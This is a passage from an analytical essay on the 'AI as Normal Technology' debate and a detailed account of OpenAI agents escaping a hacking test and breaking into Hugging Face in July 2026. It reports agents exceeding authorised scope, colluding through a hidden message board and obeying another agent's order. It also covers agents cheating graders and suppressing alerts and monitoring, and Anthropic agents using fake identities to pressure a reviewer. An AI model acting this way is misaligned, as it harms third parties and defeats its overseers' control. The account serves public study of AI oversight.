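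A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage. A legislator who cites their essay to block a law on deepfakes has therefore misread it.

### Not the same as saying that AI doesn't work

Because Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil*, readers often group them with critics who doubt that AI does much, but they reject the label of AI sceptics. Unlike Bender, who rejects the term "artificial intelligence", they apply their theory to everything people call AI. They expect AI's long-run effects to be on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In the guide, they tell readers not to treat the disappointing launch of GPT-5 as support for their theory, because they had never predicted that capabilities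 would stop improving.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that institutions such as hospitals and law firms change slowly. The new theorems that have been a problem for others, including Farrell and Shalizi, don't contradict that claim.

Other critics of the industry disagree about the label. *Stanford, are you awake?*, a statement by AI critics at the university, describes AI as a product of institutions and labour arrangements, and calls for governing it as a normal technology, like aviation. The education writer Audrey Watters took the opposite side in a November talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). One reason to refuse the label is that "normal" can make a product's arrival sound inevitable. A school board that sees a chatbot as a technology like electricity may not feel that it can vote against it, even though it can.

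### The case that AI is abnormal

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon exceeds human abilities. Alexander and colleagues expect this recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years.

The critics first object that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users of AI, while the boldest determine how fast it spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training sessions before it installs a sepsis detector, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without asking anyone. The critics cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the guide with a survey by the American Medical Association. Most of the doctors surveyed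 used AI, but for tasks such as transcribing their notes, and about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. The two surveys evidently counted different things. Even so, a doctor who asks for a second opinion still decides on the treatment and can still be held liable for malpractice.

Alexander and colleagues have a better argument about which users matter. In their scenario, these are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company has expert staff, few regulations and strong reasons to use its newest model at once, so slow adoption in the average office would not hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better AI research would not remove the obstacles outside the lab, such as the need to test a drug on patients. This reply is more convincing about the economy than about danger, since a system could do great damage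 from inside a lab before any hospital had adopted it.

The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn. Alexander and colleagues point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the decades that self-driving cars needed reflect how much data today's AI requires, not a law of nature. A reader who had taught motorcycling replied that learners may need few examples because they already have abilities such as balance. Either way, nobody has shown that machines must always learn more slowly than people. But faster learning would not shorten every experiment, such as a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years.

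On superintelligence, Alexander and colleagues mock the claim that intelligence is too vague to compare. By the same reasoning, they argue, no machine is larger than a human, since size might mean height, weight or volume, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger. They also see no reason why current human ability should be the limit of any skill. In forecasting, for example, talented amateurs called superforecasters beat earlier forecasters, and better ways of combining predictions then beat the best individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is their own point, because people improve by using better tools. This reply makes their position harder to test, because if the human side may use any AI, an AI working alone can win only when people make its answers worse. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is nearly the situation in chess, where a person paired with a program does best by letting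 it choose the moves.

They also disagree about whether control can replace alignment. Alexander and colleagues accept that permissions and monitoring will work for a while. They borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all threats to one's computer into Mossad (Israel's intelligence agency) and everyone else. Good passwords protect against everyone else, but an intelligence agency that faces a rival like Mossad also has to worry about whether its own employees are loyal, which corresponds to the problem of alignment. The comparison assumes an AI with a rival agency's skill and persistence, which Narayanan and Kapoor think people can avoid creating. But if AI systems guard other AI systems, their plan still depends on somebody knowing that the guards are trustworthy.

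Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about events that have not happened yet. They also reject the usual practice of counting a 10 per cent chance of a disaster as a tenth of the disaster, because they think nobody has a sound basis for the 10 per cent. Alexander and colleagues answer that forecasts of nuclear war are shaky too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter at 40 per cent or more. Alexander and colleagues also recall that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the coronavirus because predictions of its global spread still rested on unproven assumptions. They are right on this point, because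 not knowing a probability is no reason to treat it as zero, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves worry about risks that nobody can calculate, such as the loss of social trust.

Others have since made many of the same points. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, was written without knowledge of Alexander's reply. Its author later acknowledged that the two overlap a great deal, though the essay had another year of evidence to draw on. The essay attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's view mainly to wishful thinking, which its author admits to sharing. Wishful thinking may explain the view's popularity, but that doesn't make the view false. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) reduces the dispute to whether AI can learn everything that people can do. To show that it can, theahura proposes paying enough people to record themselves doing a task, then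 training on the recordings. It is striking that this argument for AI being abnormal relies on a very large number of data workers.

### What the two sides agree on

In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined three *AI 2027* authors in a statement organised by the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. The statement, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven points of agreement. Much of it depends on the term "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and cheaper. All five agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the result will not be normal at all if somebody builds and deploys it within a decade.

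So the label depends partly on a forecast. The three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can produce it in a lab, because they think it would have to learn from long use in the real world.

All five expected the world of early 2029 to look much like that of 2025. They thought AI might still fail at booking a flight to Paris and would not be discovering new science on its own. They also agreed that AI would probably match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They thought it might do so by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

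On policy, they agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, submit to independent audits and explain why they think their systems are safe, and they warned against rapid advances in secret. Most of these are duties for companies. The five agreed on them although they did not agree on whether AI will turn out more like electricity or more like a new species.

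### Capability in late 2026

Capabilities have advanced faster than the joint statement suggested. In July 2025 the best score on Tier 4 of the FrontierMath benchmark was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent, and that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had declared the tier saturated. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

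The proof puts the forecast about new science in serious doubt, two years before its date. Narayanan and Kapoor can say that a program can check a proof in a way it can't check a drug or an economic policy, and that they always expected progress to be fastest where mistakes do little harm. That would save their general argument, but not the forecast if mathematics counts as science.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to the kind of test that they ask for. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

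Both sides can use these numbers. The gap between 98 per cent on hard mathematics and 41 per cent on paid work supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that benchmarks exaggerate usefulness. A client can't tell in advance which 59 per cent of projects will fall short, so somebody still has to check them all. However, the score on paid work rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. If it kept rising, less checking would be needed, which would weaken one of the main reasons to expect slow adoption.

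Another assumption in the joint statement has already failed, namely that AI would not be able to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. Six months after the statement, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that its agents had built an operating system for $916 from a single prompt. They found that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Even so, they accepted the "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

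Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This casts doubt on the persuasion prediction but does not directly contradict it, because the essay had already set aside small donations as something people often make willingly. A fair test would require persuading people to give up something they badly wanted to keep.

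### Adoption in late 2026

The essay has done much better on adoption. The journalist Derek Thompson discussed it in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) and agreed that AI's effects on work had been slow. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he based this on average economic growth, American unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. National figures like these can miss trouble in a single profession or among people just starting out, but they do count against the claim that AI would quickly put large numbers of people out of work.

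Revenue, however, has grown faster than forecast. Alexander and colleagues suggested that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to people is what they will pay for it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Benjamin Todd's count, in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), it was already $100 billion in July. That is very fast growth for two companies, but $100 billion is only about a third of one per cent of annual American output, and the customers are all over the world. AI is spreading quickly as a product while its effect on the whole economy remains small, roughly as electricity did in its early years.

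That resemblance is limited evidence, because for the next few years a slow technology and a fast one that is just getting started would produce similar statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be seriously weakened if companies handed important decisions to AI so quickly that regulators couldn't keep up. In 2025 they named this as something to watch and said they had not yet seen an example.

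### How their position has moved

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, though they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved it. They now give self-improvement more attention. In a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break such as self-improvement, and that people should take the possibility seriously. Narayanan added that no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

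In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in November that will study, among other things, the prospects of self-improvement. They still expect human organisations to limit the pace of change more than AI's abilities do, and still want resilience at the centre of policy, with alignment as one defence among many. But they now say that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change", whereas in 2025 they emphasised avoiding drastic measures. The two positions are compatible, because rebuilding institutions is different from banning models, but the word "normal" fits the newer one less well.

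Kapoor and Narayanan made their most important clarification in their May reply to Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but not their view of risk. They explained that their argument about slow adoption applies only to the economy. It doesn't extend to misuse such as cyberattacks, because attackers can do damage without first reorganising a company around AI. Their confidence about misuse depends instead on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers do, and on governments investing in resilience, which they admit governments have been reluctant to do.

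### Normal effects and answerable companies

The claim that AI is normal is separate from the claim that companies are responsible for it, though people who argue about this essay often treat them as one. The history that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on shows that a technology can be ordinary without anyone answering for it. Cars were a normal technology in their sense, but for decades hardly anyone thought that manufacturers were responsible for safety. The harms of social media are hard to trace to any one product decision, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulators were slow to act.

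People who see a technology as exceptional can still hold its makers responsible. Nuclear power stations are not ordinary factories, and many countries make their operators pay for accidents even without proof of fault. Alexander and colleagues, who expect AI to be the most abnormal technology in history, support transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports. They also say they would regulate corporate AI first, because they expect it to become dangerous long before open models do. A company that knows it may be building something unprecedented has more reason to take care and less excuse for failing to do so.

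Someone could reject Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast entirely and still accept their view that developers and deployers should bear primary responsibility for accidents. After the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, a lawyer for the victims would have needed to show only who built the agents, who ran them and what those people could have done differently, without settling whether AI is like electricity.

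## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

OpenAI built the agents that broke into Hugging Face, chose the test they were taking and ran them on its own computers. Few AI incidents can be traced so clearly to one company. Yet people have argued since July about whether the agents went rogue or the company was careless, often as if only one could be true.

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by using software flaws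 and login details that people had left exposed online.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reported that the intruder was by then known to have reached several credentials and some internal datasets, and that Hugging Face had found no changes to its public models.

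### "Rogue" agents and AI "civilizations"

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It also disclosed that it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had deliberately left other safeguards off. Five weeks later, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the event a "warning shot" and wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed". Neither statement contains the word "rogue" or "alien", though OpenAI's chief scientist used "alien" that September in an essay that also discusses the incident.

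Journalists introduced the word "rogue", and some of them attributed it to OpenAI. The BBC's headline, cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, was "OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched 'unprecedented' cyber-attack". NPR ran *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Cluley (2026), in *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, collected others, including one in which an agent "hacked startup by itself, OpenAI reveals". Critics of autonomy language object to headlines like that one because OpenAI appears only as the source of the news. The headline writers left out more of OpenAI's role than the company did, since OpenAI had admitted in its own statement that it had switched off safeguards.

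In its August post, however, OpenAI writes that agents exploit, discover, share and collaborate, but sometimes leaves people out when describing its own lapses. It writes that certain protections "were not applied" and that the importance of the agents' messages was "not apparent" to the leaders who responded. Elsewhere in the post, it says plainly that "we did not extend" its strongest safeguards to all internal tests, and that the incident should never have occurred.

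People described the agents in grander terms after OpenAI revealed that they had worked together by using an internal server as a message board, where some called themselves a "swarm" or "collective". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of AI "civilizations" and, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026), nicknamed individual agents after figures from ancient Macedonia and Rome. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) also cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who saw "a whole emergent AI society", and Representative Ted Lieu, who wrote that the agents had picked a leader and had "kamikaze agents".

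These descriptions exaggerate things that did happen. The evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent did coordinate others, but it sent only about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the rest. Many agents stopped on 12 July when their test runs ended.

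Higgins makes the opposite mistake by writing that the agents coordinated "as they were instructed to do". METR found that OpenAI had meant these agents to be fully isolated from one another. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and thinks the habit spread from that training.

### The decisions that "rogue" leaves out

*Models Don't Go Rogue*, by the researcher Eryk Salvaggio in Cybernetic Forests, gives the fullest argument that human decisions explain the break-in. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that would have held the models back, to see how far they could go. It gave them tasks with no known solution and no way to quit, and let them fetch software through a server that was itself connected to the internet. Then it left them running without monitoring them. Salvaggio calls a description that omits these decisions "the system from nowhere".

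OpenAI's own figures support the point about tasks. When the company looked back, it found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. By that count, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

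Salvaggio overstates some details. OpenAI kept its controls on network access, although they failed, and its security tools raised alerts. A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. METR adds that ExploitGym's developers included impossible tasks by accident, because it is often hard to tell whether anyone can exploit a particular flaw. These points do little to excuse OpenAI, because before the incident it could have counted the tasks that no earlier model had solved as easily as it could afterward.

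Salvaggio also objects to the number 1,200, because readers could take it to mean 1,200 different systems. Nearly all of the agents were copies of one model, each running separately, and copies tend to make the same mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each miss an error 10 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If the reviewers are copies with the same blind spot, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Salvaggio prefers to call the agents a "stochastic flock", after Bender and colleagues' "stochastic parrots", to avoid suggesting that they have a mind.

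But the copies did not all behave alike. OpenAI published the reasoning of one agent that saw others gaining control of Hugging Face's computers, called this "clearly unethical" and refused to join. METR also found that agents working together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Salvaggio is still right that there weren't 1,200 independent minds, but this is little comfort to anyone worried about AI agents, because a flaw in a model is present in every copy that a company runs.

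In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compares OpenAI to someone who straps a weedwhacker to a dog to clear the backyard. If the dog jumped the fence and damaged cars, people would say it was stupid to attach something dangerous to an unpredictable animal, not that the dog went rogue. Newport calls it "spectacularly negligent" to let such an AI system run unwatched for days. He thinks the word "rogue" benefits AI companies, since it is good business for them "to keep us scared instead of angry".

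The comparison works because a dog does act on its own. Newport can accept that the system is autonomous and still blame the person who let it loose, and its unpredictability makes that person more to blame. Chan and colleagues think about agents and their makers in a similar way, although Newport would probably dislike their vocabulary.

Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth as saying that such language "makes the challenge of control much harder than it already is". Ahmed, an editor at Fortune, adds that the language is convenient for technology companies, because people who think that agents act autonomously will stop holding humans responsible. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says the framing lets OpenAI "absolve themselves of any responsibility"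 while making its models look unstoppable.

Ahmed also borrows the phrase "accountability laundering" from the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who used it at a conference in Barcelona in 2026, before the break-in. Crawford was describing a shell game in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can each say that nobody knows yet who is responsible. Her description fits agents that several companies have a hand in, but it hardly fits this case, because OpenAI was designer, deployer and user at once. OpenAI could have blamed the supplier of the flawed server software or the people who had exposed their passwords, but in its August post it blamed neither for the incident.

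### Was it an advertisement?

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, an opinion piece in The Guardian, *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* (2026), warned that talk of how dangerous AI is also suggests to investors that it is powerful. It noted that in 2019 OpenAI had called GPT-2, a weak model by later standards, too risky to release.

The law professor Kate Klonick (2026) makes the argument more carefully in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*. She thinks OpenAI described its own failure "in the register of awe", so that the apology also served as an advertisement, but she does not think it staged the attack. Even the remedy looked like a sale, since OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives defenders access to the same kind of model. The July statement supports her argument, as it includes a chart of how well AI models perform in simulated attacks and encourages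 other security teams to apply for access.

But OpenAI did not invent the attack's sophistication. Five days before OpenAI named itself as the source, Hugging Face described the attack as unlike anything it had handled. Klonick also says that the evidence shows ordinary firms cutting corners. It does, but it also shows the agents finding previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems, which does not usually happen when a firm cuts corners with ordinary software. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* cites a Reuters report of earlier incidents at OpenAI, including one in which an agent left notes on how to get around the company's constraints. If OpenAI had wanted free publicity, it would have had little reason to leave those incidents for reporters to find.

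### Did the agents do what they were told?

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He thought the agent had simply cheated, but that letting it get so far was "probably slightly reckless". The magazine's earlier story, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, had said that the agent "ran amok".

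Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagreed with Woodward in the same article. He said "rogue" could mean that a model develops malicious goals of its own, or that its behaviour goes far beyond what its makers intended. He did not claim the first had happened, but he thought the second "definitely" had. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the tasks, but hacking another company was not an acceptable way to do it.

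The records published in August support Hobbhahn's view. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", and METR found that agents joined in despite recognising this. Such text shows that the agents did not simply lack the information that Hugging Face was off limits, though it does not prove that a model understands a rule as a person would.

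The attack did not help the agents pass the test. Many had worked out the hidden text days earlier by cheating in another way. They kept going because they had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. The agents were therefore acting on a mistaken guess about how they would be graded, rather than following their instructions or the test's actual rules.

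In one case, an agent followed an order from another agent, not a person. It had stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". The other agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust such instructions.

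Newport argues instead that a language model produces text that is plausible but does not necessarily follow human norms, so it may produce a plan to steal the answers as readily as any other plan. He contrasts this with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which nobody expects to start studying something else. But AlphaFold has no tools and no open-ended task, so it could not break into anything however it was designed. Newport also understates the role of later training. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly tried to cheat by searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools, and that the training then reinforced this.

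That finding supports both camps. It traces the behaviour to choices made by OpenAI, as the critics want, and it shows that those choices led to conduct OpenAI did not want, which risk-focused researchers call misalignment. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell, who compares the behaviour to that of a chess program that beats him. He may not like the result, but the program is only pursuing its objective. Russell has warned for years about what such programs could do as they become more capable, yet he explains the behaviour here without describing AI as an alien mind.

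### Other companies and a government tester

OpenAI's carelessness may not be enough to explain the break-in, because other companies disclosed similar incidents in the weeks that followed. Anthropic revealed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Meta announced that one of its agents had exploited a flaw in another company's service to get into its servers. *The rise of rogue AI agents*, a blog post by CultureAI, which sells security products, says that neither company noticed at the time. A later review of 141,000 test runs and a notification from a testing partner revealed the incidents.

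The most awkward case for the critics comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Ahmed reports that agents running Anthropic's Mythos model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. One of them created fake online identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code, but that person refused. The institute said it had never seen autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting". It also reported "unsanctioned" actions by an OpenAI model.

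A government institute has no shares to sell, so a wish to impress investors cannot explain its report. Inventing false identities to deceive a volunteer also doesn't seem to count as following instructions. Seth said that the agents "in the Anthropic case" were doing exactly what people had told them to do. Even if that is right about the incident he had in mind, it doesn't extend to the agents at OpenAI or at the institute.

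Crawford's shell game is more relevant here than in OpenAI's case. Anthropic trained the model, but the institute set up the test and was supposed to contain it. If the malicious code had got through and harmed someone, each could plausibly have blamed the other.

These disclosures also weaken one defence of the companies. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's test was "totally normal" and that what had changed was the models' capability. He may be right, but if several laboratories kept using a normal procedure after their models had become too capable for it, the procedure was inadequate at all of them.

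### Human decisions and unplanned behaviour

The table lists the decisions people at OpenAI made alongside the actions the agents took that no one had planned. It draws on the company's August post and its technical report about the incident.

| Dates in 2026 | What people decided | What nobody planned |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI trained new research models, whose agents shared one server for software packages. In late May a team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. | Agents left notes for one another on the server and found a way onto the internet. |
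| 26 June to 4 July | After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that they did not need to stop the test. | Agents gained control of the server and used it so heavily that it failed. |
| 5 to 8 July | Staff took the server offline, fixed the flaws they knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. | Agents set up a new message board by another method on 8 July. |
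| 8 to 13 July | OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards and without the monitors that read a model's reasoning. | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, while some others refused. |
| 13 to 21 July | Staff investigated an alert on 19 July, began stopping the tests, and told Hugging Face and then the public. | Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. |

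OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents, and on 27 June its staff considered doing so and decided against it. People inside the company may also have warned it. In a late-July post about the break-in, Newport cites a Financial Times report that people had warned OpenAI of a possible "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were unsurprised when one happened. OpenAI therefore has little basis for claiming a responsibility gap for unforeseeable harm.

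But the gaps people left do not fully explain the agents' behaviour. Staff closed the routes they knew about, and within about a day of the tests restarting, the agents had found new ones. Klonick ends her article by saying that Congress should "regulate the door" that somebody left open, but in July, after OpenAI closed one route, the agents got out through another that it did not know existed.

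The public knows much more about the agents than about the people. Anyone can now read what an agent wrote before it attacked Hugging Face, but not why the staff on call thought the test could continue. OpenAI decided which dates METR could examine and excluded its own investigation and planned remedies from the inquiry. It could also remove non-public information from the final report, although METR says that it withheld nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. Higgins complains that METR could not assess how well the safeguards had worked. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, by a risk-focused commentator on LessWrong, similarly objects that OpenAI's own report contains almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'.

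### Researchers who feared this also blamed OpenAI

Most people who worry about losing control of AI held OpenAI responsible for the break-in, though critics often accuse them of excusing companies. Hobbhahn, for example, said, "You're building the AI. You have to be able to contain it," and thought OpenAI was lucky that its agents had hit another AI company rather than ordinary people.

Stephen Casper, who researches AI safety and teaches public policy at Harvard, criticised OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI had announced that it now evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step separately. Casper responded that it evidently hadn't done so before, and that the practice should be standard. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, said in PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that when an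 agent writes that it is attacking another company and may not be authorised to, some other system should be checking for exactly those words.

OpenAI has since estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding its commercial products can make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around them during ExploitGym. If that had cut the number of attackers by the same factor, there would have been about seven instead of 700, though one agent was enough to start the message board.

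In *OpenAI's rogue agents are a wake-up call*, published in the Guardian the day after OpenAI's announcement, the journalist Shakeel Hashim used the language that critics object to, writing that the agents had broken out and were acting of their own accord. But he concluded that nobody seems to have reliable ways to curb extremely powerful AI systems, which is a complaint about the people who build them anyway. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in a Fortune commentary that such a hack was only a matter of time and that it had exposed a blind spot in AI policy (Toner, 2026). The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, called the incident the clearest warning shot so far.

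The models kept running on OpenAI's computers throughout, which should temper both "escape" and "of their own accord". Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the incident an early example of an AI system that has gone rogue, but points out that the agents never copied themselves out of the company. OpenAI could have switched them off at any moment if it had known what they were doing. Risk-focused researchers fear a later system whose makers would not know what it was doing and could not switch it off.

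The two camps therefore agree about who is to blame but not about what to do. Newport wants companies to stop building agents around language models. Klonick wants incident reports, outside audits of test environments, liability for harm to third parties and security standards for internal tests, none of which requires believing in rogue machines. Risk-focused researchers can support her whole list but doubt that it is enough, because the agents will keep getting better at finding ways out. A reader of Newport's blog made the same objection to him. The reader compared the incident to the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that, like OpenAI's agents, never goes rogue in Newport's sense, but pursues a harmless goal so single-mindedly that it causes a catastrophe.

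### What OpenAI has faced since

The reaction of public officials is some evidence against the claim that talk of rogue agents protects companies. The day after the announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu defended it by saying that powerful AI systems "can go rogue", but the bill would place duties on companies. Those with at least $500 million in AI revenue would have to report safety incidents and be able to shut their systems down, or face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick thinks a kill switch addresses the too-powerful machine that OpenAI described, and not the actual failures, which were poor containment and missing oversight. She has a point about the switch, but the bill also requires incident reporting, which she herself calls for.

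On 4 August, fifteen state attorneys general condemned "OpenAI's unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and what they called its inability to control its dangerous products in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). They told the company to preserve documents. According to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), whose office led the group, they also asked it not to punish whistleblowers and to stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could show that it had them under control. Three weeks later, Alabama subpoenaed the company. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) wrote that "OpenAI unleashed an experimental artificial intelligence model", which names the company as the actor. The state is investigating possible violations of its deceptive trade practices law and other consumer protection laws, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach*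 (2026).

The most serious legal threat came on 16 November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to the lawsuit, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. The suit is too new for a court to have tested these allegations.

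Bonta's lawyers describe the models as wrongdoers that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". Critics would dislike this language, but the same sentence begins by saying that OpenAI "developed, trained and evaluated" the models. The more alarming the models' conduct appears, the worse it looks for OpenAI to have run them with the safeguards off. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also says in a single sentence that the agents "went rogue" and that the company allegedly endangered the public.

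OpenAI has not blamed the agents, and California's AB 316 would forbid that defence anyway. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the lawsuit singles the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This response is understandable as public relations, since Anthropic and Meta have had incidents of their own. It may be less useful in court, because OpenAI would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable after saying that the whole industry knew of it.

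Hugging Face has shown little interest in a dispute with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, and called it "mind-blowing" that everything had happened autonomously. If Hugging Face doesn't sue, any request for a court to hold OpenAI responsible would have to come from public officials or outsiders, such as the campaign groups behind the November complaint against five AI companies.

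So far the clearest consequences for OpenAI are ones it imposed on itself. It shut down and encrypted the research model, paused some training of models intended for release, and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Monitors must now read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or tests. OpenAI has also reversed the presumption that let the June test continue. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

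Those rules depend on alerts reaching someone. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI can also relax its own rules when they become too expensive, but it would need a judge's permission to depart from the court orders that Bonta is seeking.

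## The OpenAI essay "An Alien Mind"

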